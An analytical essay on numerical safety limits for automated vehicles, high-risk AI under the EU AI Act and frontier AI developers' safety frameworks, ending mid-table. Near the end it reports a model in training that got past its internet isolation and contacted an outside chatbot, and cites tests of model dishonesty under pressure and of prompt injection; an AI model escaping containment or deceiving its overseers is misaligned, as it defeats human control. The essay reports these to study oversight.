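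Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the figure "merely one example" in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's research centre. They would accept deaths per kilometre or per trip, injury rates, collision rates, or a qualitative measure, and suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and a self-driving shuttle with buses. If nobody has good data on the comparable service, the manufacturer can propose expert judgement to the authority.

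The footnote attributes the figure to current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Neither the footnote nor the guidance's explanation of it gives the deaths, hours or years behind the calculation, so a manufacturer cannot reproduce it. Road crashes kill about 20,000 people a year in the EU. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, that would mean 200 billion hours of driving a year, or almost two hours a day for each of the EU's nearly 300 million motor vehicles. Most probably run for less, so the real rate is likely to be somewhat above 10⁻⁷, and the figure looks rounded to the nearest power of ten. It still has a better basis than the 200 Metre Standard.

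The regulation handles some other numbers much better. If a vehicle or cyclist cuts in front of an automated car closing at 60 kilometres an hour, the car must avoid a collision whenever impact is more than 1.64 seconds away at the cut-in. The regulation lists its assumptions: 0.1 seconds to start braking, 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The closing speed is 16.7 metres per second, so the limit is 16.7/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2, or 1.64 seconds. Anyone who disagrees with the braking assumptions can recalculate the limit, and a test crew can check on a track in an afternoon whether a car meets it.

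A limit per hour also allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre than fast ones. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle that averages 25 kilometres an hour is allowed four deaths per billion kilometres, but a lorry that averages 100 is allowed only one. A robotaxi company could also lower its hourly rate if its cars spent more time in traffic jams. These are good reasons for the guidance's preference for a limit specific to each use.

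Aviation regulators' guidance explains more explicitly how they derived their better-known limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours (10⁻⁷). Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The assumption of 100 is arbitrary, but because it is stated, engineers can challenge it. As the derivation shows, 10⁻⁹ applies to one kind of failure, while the EU's 10⁻⁷ covers deaths from all causes, so the two figures are not competing safety standards.

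The EU has amended the regulation without changing the footnote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) adds detailed tests for automated parking and has the approval authority set their pass and fail criteria. The amendment is a step towards lifting a cap of 1,500 registrations per year for each vehicle type, starting with parking. In May 2025, the Commission planned to lift the cap for the other uses by 2026 (European Commission, 2025).

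The cap limits the damage if a manufacturer's estimate is wrong. If 1,500 vehicles each run 20 hours a day at exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they will cause about one death a year. If the true rate is ten times higher, they will cause about 11, far fewer than a million vehicles would cause with the same error.

### Thirty million hours without a death

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to prove with road data alone that its vehicles meet the EU figure. The calculation is short if fatal crashes occur independently, at a constant rate, and each kills one person. For a rate of λ deaths per hour, the chance of seeing no deaths in T hours is e^(−λT). To reject every rate above 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence, the manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent when λ is 10⁻⁷:

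e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and T ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours.

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running 20 hours a day accumulates 7.3 million hours a year, so the test takes about 4.1 years if there are no deaths and longer if there are any.

| Deaths during the test | Hours needed | Years for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 4.1 |
| 1 | 47 million | 6.5 |
| 2 | 63 million | 8.6 |
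| 5 | 105 million | 14.4 |

Safe systems can also fail the test. A vehicle with half the permitted death rate has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. Manufacturers must report the uncertainty of their results, but the footnote does not specify a confidence level, so a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether the same record is good enough.

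Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA recognised this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), arguing that nobody could test software for long enough to establish aviation's rates. The 1,000 vehicles above would need about 410 years to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular workaround, in which several teams write the same program and the versions outvote a faulty one. The calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

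In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for a certain time without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A claim of much higher reliability therefore needs support mostly from evidence other than the test record.

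Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American fatality rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At that speed, the American rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the EU figure is nearly three times as strict and would take nearly three times as many hours to demonstrate.

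Aviation regulators avoid the problem by combining tests of separate parts. For software errors, they require a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse, rather than a probability of failure. Any proposal to certify AI systems by a fixed failure probability needs a substitute for these methods or a much higher limit.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three approaches for vehicles:

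- **Simulating scenarios.** Developers run many versions of each traffic situation and weight the results by how often the situation occurs. This is fast, but a wrong weight or a missing situation distorts the answer however many simulations they run.
- **Replaying real trips.** Developers test a particular software version against complete logs of earlier driving, and estimate how often it would have crashed and how badly. The difficulty is that other drivers in a log cannot react to anything the new software does differently.
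- **Splitting up the failure.** If a camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 1,000, both should miss only one in ten million, and developers can test each sensor separately. As with a mine's timer and battery, this assumes independent errors, and thick fog can blind both sensors at once.

All three are useful and much better than waiting four years, but they move the uncertainty from the number of hours to the assumptions, where it is harder for an outsider to see.

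### What robotaxis have shown so far

The most evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The robotaxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent). Waymo's employees wrote the study, but the crash data come from reports that American law requires, so outsiders can check most of the work.

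This is strong evidence that the vehicles injured fewer people than human drivers did in those places, but much weaker evidence about deaths. If the vehicles averaged 15 miles an hour, which seems reasonable for city traffic, they drove for about 3.8 million hours, roughly an eighth of the driving time without a death that the EU figure would require. By September 2025 Waymo had reached 127 million miles, or about 8.5 million hours at the same speed, and reported a reduction of about 90 per cent in serious crashes.

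In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but Ciuffo and colleagues describe the EU figure as covering deaths of road users involved in the accident, which, read literally, includes this one. One death in 3.8 million hours gives an upper confidence bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 12 times the EU figure. Excluding crashes that the vehicle did not cause would be fairer to the manufacturer, but someone would have to decide who caused each crash, and the human average used for comparison would have to exclude the same kind of crash.

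A growing fleet will eventually drive the 30 million hours needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, though demonstrating 10⁻⁹ is hopeless. But the software will have changed many times by then. If a company with 1,000 vehicles updates the software every month, each version drives only about 600,000 hours. If there are no deaths in those hours, the upper bound on the fatality rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 50 times the EU figure. To count the hours driven by earlier versions, the company has to argue that the new version is no more dangerous than they were.

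That argument is often reasonable. An update that changes the screen for passengers should not affect braking. A retrained model for recognising pedestrians is different, because it may improve on average but get worse in a few situations that nobody tested. As with drones that share software, a mistake in an update also reaches every vehicle that installs it, so the crashes are no longer independent. The EU regulation requires each vehicle to record which software version was running when a collision or emergency manoeuvre occurred, so investigators can at least count the events for each version separately.

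New routes cause a similar problem, because driving on city streets at 40 kilometres an hour provides little evidence about safety on a motorway, where crashes are rarer but more often fatal. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to define each system's operating conditions, including the weather, light, type of road and, where relevant, area. The vehicle must stop safely when it reaches the limits of those conditions. This keeps it inside the declared conditions, but the mix of conditions during testing may still differ from the mix on future trips.

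Because of these gaps, EU oversight continues after approval. An authority may accept the remaining risk on the basis of documents, audits and tests, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. It must report serious crashes without delay and report on performance every year. This is sensible, but much of the evidence on whether the original estimate was right then comes from the system's use among the public.

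### Rules that start from a good driver

Other regulators begin with a standard of conduct. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts: a UN Regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and a parallel technical regulation that is a template for others, such as the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the binding text as number 185.

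Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected this in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the binding regulation better, since the treaty behind it normally allows countries about six months to object.

The manufacturer has to present a safety case showing that the vehicle avoids collisions, obeys traffic law, hands control back safely and has a safe fallback when something goes wrong, according to Inside Global Tech's account of the draft. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that the case must show any remaining risk is below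 an "unreasonable" level.

A co-chair of the group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the accompanying guidance, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. It presumes no single approach to be better, so two companies could satisfy the same rule with quite different ideas of what such a driver would do.

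Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make roads safer overall. The government began collecting evidence on what the statement should contain in June 2025. The Act specifies no death rate, but the second aim is at least partly statistical, because examining one vehicle can't show whether the roads have become safer.

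A careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or racing, and they cause a large share of deaths. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that accident totals do not separate careful drivers from the rest, and that data on fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. They suggest that manufacturers compensate by choosing a more ambitious limit. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, an automated vehicle that only matches the average kills twice as many people per hour as a careful driver does.

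Investigators can also apply a standard of conduct to a single event. If a robotaxi hits a child who runs out from behind a van, they can ask how fast a careful driver would have been going and when that driver would have braked. A rate of 10⁻⁷ doesn't help them answer, because even a fleet that meets it will eventually kill someone. The rulings on the Orkan and the Mekelle bombing relied on a similar judgement about what a responsible commander would have done.

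But automated vehicles make different mistakes from human drivers. They never get drunk, yet they may fail to recognise something that any learner driver would understand. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses in Austin when children could have been crossing. The company reported no injuries, so a count of deaths or injuries would not have revealed the fault. The fault is obvious when the robotaxis are compared with a careful driver, who would have stopped.

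### Who an average protects

The main reason to set a number is that it makes companies easier to compare and hold accountable. If three companies each explain in several hundred pages why their vehicle drives like a careful human, few people outside the industry can tell which is safest. A newspaper could compare them if they all published deaths and serious injuries per million hours, counted in the same way. A government that sets a number also has to admit how many deaths it is accepting. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a million automated vehicles running ten hours a day would cause about 365 deaths a year. That may be acceptable if human drivers would have caused 800, but voters should know about it.

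The EU footnote loses much of this advantage because it lets each manufacturer choose its own measure. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for acceptance criteria stricter than current safety levels, so that automation would help to reduce deaths. It also asked for the criteria to cover serious injuries.

Counting injuries also shortens the test. If serious injuries are ten times as common as deaths, the corresponding limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and running 1,000 vehicles for about five months without a serious injury would be enough to show that they meet it. Injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, however, because a vehicle could prevent many moderate crashes in towns and still have a rare, deadly fault at high speed.

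The best argument against a single rate is that it counts all deaths together, regardless of who dies. Suppose human drivers cause ten deaths in 100 million hours, seven of them people in vehicles and three of them pedestrians. Over the same number of hours, an automated fleet kills two people in vehicles and six pedestrians. Its rate is 20 per cent below the EU figure, but it kills twice as many pedestrians. Most of the benefit goes to people who chose to ride in a car, while the added risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The EU regulation forbids a system to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those outside it, but regulators cannot tell from a total death rate whether the system complies.

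A regulator could set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles. This would be fairer, but proving that vehicles met the limits would take much longer. To show that they met a limit of three pedestrian deaths per 100 million hours, 1,000 vehicles would have to drive for nearly 14 years without killing a pedestrian.

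## The EU AI Act: accuracy duties without a number, and a proposal to add one

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, does not set or suggest a failure rate. Its strictest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as filtering job applications, scoring people for credit, marking exams and recognising faces. These duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

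### Appropriate accuracy, acceptable risk

According to *Article 15*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not define "appropriate". It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but these would show how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum level.

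The choice of metric can matter as much as the level. Suppose 5 in 100 job applicants are suitable. Software that rejects everyone is right 95 per cent of the time, and a provider could truthfully declare that figure. An employer would learn much more from the share of suitable applicants the software rejects, which is 100 per cent.

*Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Considering the whole system is sensible because ten separate hazards that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year together have a chance of almost 1 in 100. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's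 purpose.

The Act therefore requires thresholds but leaves providers to choose the numbers. Providers must do so before testing, a safeguard the Gotovina trial lacked, because the judges there chose their limit when they already had the crater evidence. But a provider can get around this safeguard by trying the software informally, finding, for example, that it rejects 7 per cent of suitable applicants, and setting the threshold at 8 per cent before running the official test.

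### Who picks the threshold and who checks it

Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The provider has to run the risk management process, so in practice it makes that judgement first and picks the threshold. Under Article 43, whether anyone else checks the result before sale depends on what the system is used for.

| Use | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|
| Jobs, education, credit, policing, migration, courts and several others | The provider |
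| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the official European standards, and otherwise an independent assessor or a public authority |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own law |

Providers that check themselves compare their own technical documentation with the Act's requirements, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. A company that sells software for filtering job applications can choose the threshold, run the test and decide whether the result is good enough. National authorities can investigate later, and the Commission can extend independent assessment to more uses. But an authority that considers a threshold of 8 per cent too lenient would have to argue that it is not "appropriate", without a figure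 in the law to support it.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the wording of Articles 9 and 15 unchanged. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider could therefore keep selling an old recruitment filter for years without testing it against a threshold.

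The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. A number in the accuracy standard would therefore become the limit in practice for most companies.

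The standards that could contain such a number are not finished. A standard on quality management took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the risk management standard as still in development. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May. Comments on the accuracy and robustness draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) entry *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025).

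The Serbian entry describes high-level requirements that apply across AI systems. A document covering both exam marking and face recognition is unlikely to set a single error rate, so providers will probably still choose their own thresholds after it appears.

### A public limit and a statistical test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose taking this choice away from providers. A public authority would set and publish an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The provider would then have to show by a statistical test that the system's failure rate is within the limit. Testers need only the system's outputs, not its code, so an outside assessor could repeat the test.

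The test uses two methods that Levy had developed earlier with colleagues. One of them, RoMA, measures how a system reacts to small random changes in a single input. For a photograph of a pedestrian that the system recognises correctly, it works as follows:

1. The tester makes many copies of the photograph and disturbs each one at random, for example with glare, within the agreed range.
2. The system gives each copy a confidence score for every possible label. The tester records the highest score that any wrong label receives.
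3. The tester checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal curve, using a standard procedure called the Anderson-Darling test. If they do not, the tester rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation, which can make a lopsided distribution more symmetrical, and checks again.
4. From the average and the standard deviation, the tester calculates how much of the curve lies above the score at which the system would fail. This is the estimated failure probability for the photograph.

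Suppose the tester makes 1,000 copies, the highest wrong scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails when a wrong label scores above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and about one billionth of a normal curve lies beyond it. The tester has reached this figure without seeing a failure, since the worst of the 1,000 copies probably scored about 0.36. The method therefore needs relatively few tests, but its answer depends on the scores still following a normal curve far above the highest one measured.

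Some evidence suggests that the method works. Researchers could calculate the exact failure probabilities of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact figures. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

The companion method, gRoMA, extends the result from one photograph to a whole category. The tester draws a random set of pedestrian photographs, runs RoMA on each one the system recognises correctly, and averages the failure probabilities. A different set would give a slightly different average, so the tester adds a safety margin using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. For n photographs and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is √(ln 100 / (2n)). The system passes if the average plus the margin is at or below the authority's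 limit.

### An emergency brake with a limit of one in a billion

Levy and Perl's case study is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour and divide it among three kinds of disturbance, weighting each by how often it occurs. They treat sensor noise as always present, but give no figures for how often the other two occur or how much of the limit each disturbance may use, so the other numbers below are only illustrative.

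| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Permitted failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100 per cent | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 5 per cent | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 1 per cent | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The contributions add up to exactly 10⁻⁹. Developers can use a budget like this to see which weakness to work on and how much the total depends on the weights. If the manufacturer sells the same car in a country where drivers face glare 10 per cent of the time, the total rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ and the brake no longer meets the limit.

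Levy and Perl call the case study a proof of concept, but they report no test results. They also do not say how many photographs a tester would need, although they note that Hoeffding's formula gives the number in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, the number is ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a billion photographs a second would need 73 years, without counting the disturbed copies of each one, so the method cannot certify the limit they chose.

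Hoeffding's bound is more practical for looser limits, though still inefficient. With 10,000 photographs, its margin alone is 1.5 per cent. If the tester instead applied one random disturbance to each photograph and the system recognised all 10,000, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 0.05 per cent, without assuming a normal curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative and could force developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

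The units also differ, since the limit is per hour but the test gives a probability per disturbed photograph. A camera that takes 30 photographs a second produces 108,000 an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Missing a pedestrian in one photograph may not matter if the system detects the person in the next. Levy and Perl offer no way to convert between the probability per photograph and the rate per hour.

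A more basic problem is that the test starts only from photographs the system already gets right. If the system misses one pedestrian in 100 on a clear day, the average excludes those misses. The certificate measures only how stable correct answers are, so a provider would still need a separate accuracy figure for Article 15.

Cars are also an awkward example for the AI Act because they belong to a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. According to the EU's amending law, the separate laws on those products will adopt equivalent requirements later.

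### Odd scores, unfamiliar conditions and attackers

The normality check is a serious obstacle for systems that process text. Levy and Perl report that when testers add random typing errors, the scores often fail the check even after rescaling. The estimates can still be close. In one comparison, RoMA estimated a 94.44 per cent chance that a system's answer would survive such errors, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent. This error of 0.17 percentage points would hardly matter for a limit of 10 per cent, but it is 1.7 million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

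Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot support a formal certificate when the scores are not normally distributed. They suggest two alternatives. Testers can try every possible input, which is impractical for large systems, or they can change the range of inputs until the scores are normally distributed, for example by substituting words of similar meaning instead of adding typing errors. Levy and Perl would mark the excluded inputs as uncertified, but the certificate might then leave out changes that users actually make, such as typing errors.

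Scores that pass the check can also mislead. Suppose that one disturbance in 10 million, such as glare at a particular angle, always blinds the system. Testers who make 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 photographs have about a 90 per cent chance of never producing that disturbance. The scores look normal and the calculation gives a failure rate of one in a billion, but the true rate is at least 100 times higher. Levy and Perl list this among their method's limits and warn that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead testers to certify an unsafe system.

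The certificate's guarantee covers only the agreed range of inputs, which might not include fog. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that detects inputs outside that range and triggers a fallback, such as a safe stop. That is sensible, but the monitor may fail to detect the fog, and their risk budget does not include that risk.

They would also require a new certificate whenever the provider makes a material change to the system. Because the test is automated, retesting would be far quicker than driving millions of hours with each software version. But quick retesting makes it easier to pass by luck. At 99 per cent confidence, an unsafe system has up to a 1 in 100 chance of passing each test. If a provider submits 50 unsafe versions, each tested on a fresh set of photographs, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 39 per cent. An authority should therefore require providers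 to report every failed attempt.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method does not cover deliberate attacks. Attackers look for the rare inputs that random disturbances are likely to miss. Article 15 requires systems to resist such attacks, so a certified system could still violate the Act. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*.

These objections mostly concern the statistical test, not the idea that an authority should set the limit. An authority could publish a limit and a range of inputs, and require a simple count of failures instead of this test. It would have to choose a limit that providers can realistically test, probably nearer one in 10,000 than one in a billion.

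### Providers, standards bodies or the public

The best reason to let providers set the number is that high-risk uses differ so much. A tolerable error rate for marking exams is no guide to one for face recognition at a border, and the provider usually knows most about what its system is for. For many uses, regulators also lack the data to choose a good limit. Levy and Perl concede that emergency response and urgent medical triage have no accident record from which to derive a limit, and no public consensus on one. A limit set without either could be as poorly founded as the 200 Metre Standard.

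Some failures are also hard to count. Nobody can know for certain whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so the error rate of a recruitment filter depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Standards committees can handle such details better than a parliament can, and revise their work more quickly.

Setting an acceptable failure rate means deciding how much harm some people must bear for the benefit of others. If a police force scans 100,000 faces a day with software that falsely matches 0.1 per cent of them, it will wrongly flag about 100 people a day. The company selling the software has an interest in calling that rate acceptable.

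Standards committees are less commercially interested than a single provider, but they are a poor substitute for a public decision. Under an exceptional fast track, AI standards can skip the final formal vote if national members support the draft at the comment stage, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with their comments in the next version. This is a bad way to decide how many innocent people the police may stop, though it may be reasonable for finishing late technical documents. Public scrutiny is also limited. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, was still pressing for more openness on 27 November, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

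Levy and Perl propose that the public decide the acceptable failure rate and that standards bodies turn it into a technical standard. Levy and Perl do not say how the public should decide, which is probably the hardest part. But they are right that somebody makes this decision anyway. A provider who releases a recruitment filter with a failure-rate threshold of 8 per cent has decided that rejecting 8 in 100 suitable applicants is acceptable, even if the applicants never hear about it.

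A public limit makes most sense where failures are easy to count and the people at risk did not choose the system, as with false matches in police face recognition. An authority could start there without first deciding what counts as an error in recruitment. For other uses, a duty to publish thresholds and the reasons for them before testing would help, but Article 9 does not impose one on providers. If one company then accepted an 8 per cent error rate and a competitor achieved 3 per cent on the same measure, a regulator would have some evidence for a common limit.

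## Frontier AI: numbers in developers' safety frameworks and safety cases

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, also choose their own thresholds. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers they test for and what conditions must be met before they train or release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research non-profit METR, counted twelve such frameworks in 2025. xAI, which develops the Grok models, put two acceptable failure rates in its framework that year and has since removed both.

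### xAI's two limits

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, described a version of xAI's framework that named the company's tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a system:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
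- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

xAI did not explain how it chose either number, so readers had no way to tell why answering 4 per cent of dangerous questions was tolerable and 6 per cent was not. The framework also left out the number of queries and the level of confidence.

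The honesty limit was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 test cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning a model that pursues dangerous aims of its own. The objection is a little harsh, because a model that deceives people is harder to control, but lying under pressure in a test is very different from resisting a shutdown.

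The version of the post on LessWrong, an online forum, also quotes xAI playing down Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results on the grounds that people would use the model mainly for programming. The post notes that the limit had no exception for programming models.

The choice of test mattered at least as much as the number. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports these failure rates for one model.

| Test | Failure rate |
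|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | 0.00 |
| The same, when the user tries to trick the model into answering | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Harmful tasks for the model to carry out as an agent (AgentHarm) | 0.30 |
| Hidden instructions planted in material the model reads (AgentDojo) | 0.33 |

The model's failure rate was far below the limit of 1 in 20 in chat, but six times that limit on AgentHarm. The AgentHarm result did not breach the framework, because the limit covered only the internal biology and chemistry questions.

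xAI (2025) kept both limits in a revised framework dated 30 December 2025 and repeated a promise to add more. It removed both in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. Under that version, xAI (2026) decides whether each risk is "acceptable" after allowing for a "margin of security", and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the new framework, xAI mentions risk tiers without defining any and does not explain why it dropped the numbers.

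### OpenAI's tiers and other developers' numbers

OpenAI has two main documents. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, it does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. This second framework sorts models into tiers by capability. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and the third if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

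OpenAI tests models against performance levels fixed in advance, but its safety framework does not include those levels. A model that reaches one may have entered a new tier. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also relies on evidence from outside experts and a "holistic judgment". The clearest numbers in the framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, define how bad a harm must be to count as severe, not how likely it is allowed to be.

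OpenAI gives the benefit of the doubt to the public rather than the developer in two ways, neither of which requires a percentage. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

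In August 2026, OpenAI said that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack "many well-protected systems", without step-by-step human direction.

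The terms "many" and "well-protected" are vague, but a success rate would not clearly be better, because a model that breaks into a system on one attempt in 50 is still dangerous if it can make 50 attempts overnight.

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures that Hastings-Woodhouse cited in 2025 determined when to test a model. Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. Google DeepMind did so after a sixfold increase and OpenAI after a twofold one. More frequent testing makes a developer less likely to miss a new danger, but it does not determine how much danger is acceptable. Anthropic had also not yet defined the capabilities that would place a model at the fourth of its safety levels.

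### OpenAI's stopping times

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's path from training to public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

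The report gives no acceptable failure rate. Its most prominent figure is a 35-second limit for a central system to stop a research model's output after an order to halt. Engineers can test this easily, but it excludes the time people take to decide whether to give the order. On 20 September, a model in training got past its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

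OpenAI was more cautious about safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

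### Five failures in 200 tests

A numerical limit also needs a rule for interpreting the test results. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 5 per cent and puts 200 restricted queries to a model, which answers five. The measured rate is 2.5 per cent, but the upper confidence bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 5.2 per cent, so the model passes only if the limit applies to the measured rate. xAI's wording in 2025, an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20", didn't specify which of the two figures had to meet the limit.

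The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass each version of the rule on 200 randomly chosen queries.

| True rate of answering | Passes if the measured rate must be below 5 per cent | Passes if the upper bound must be below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
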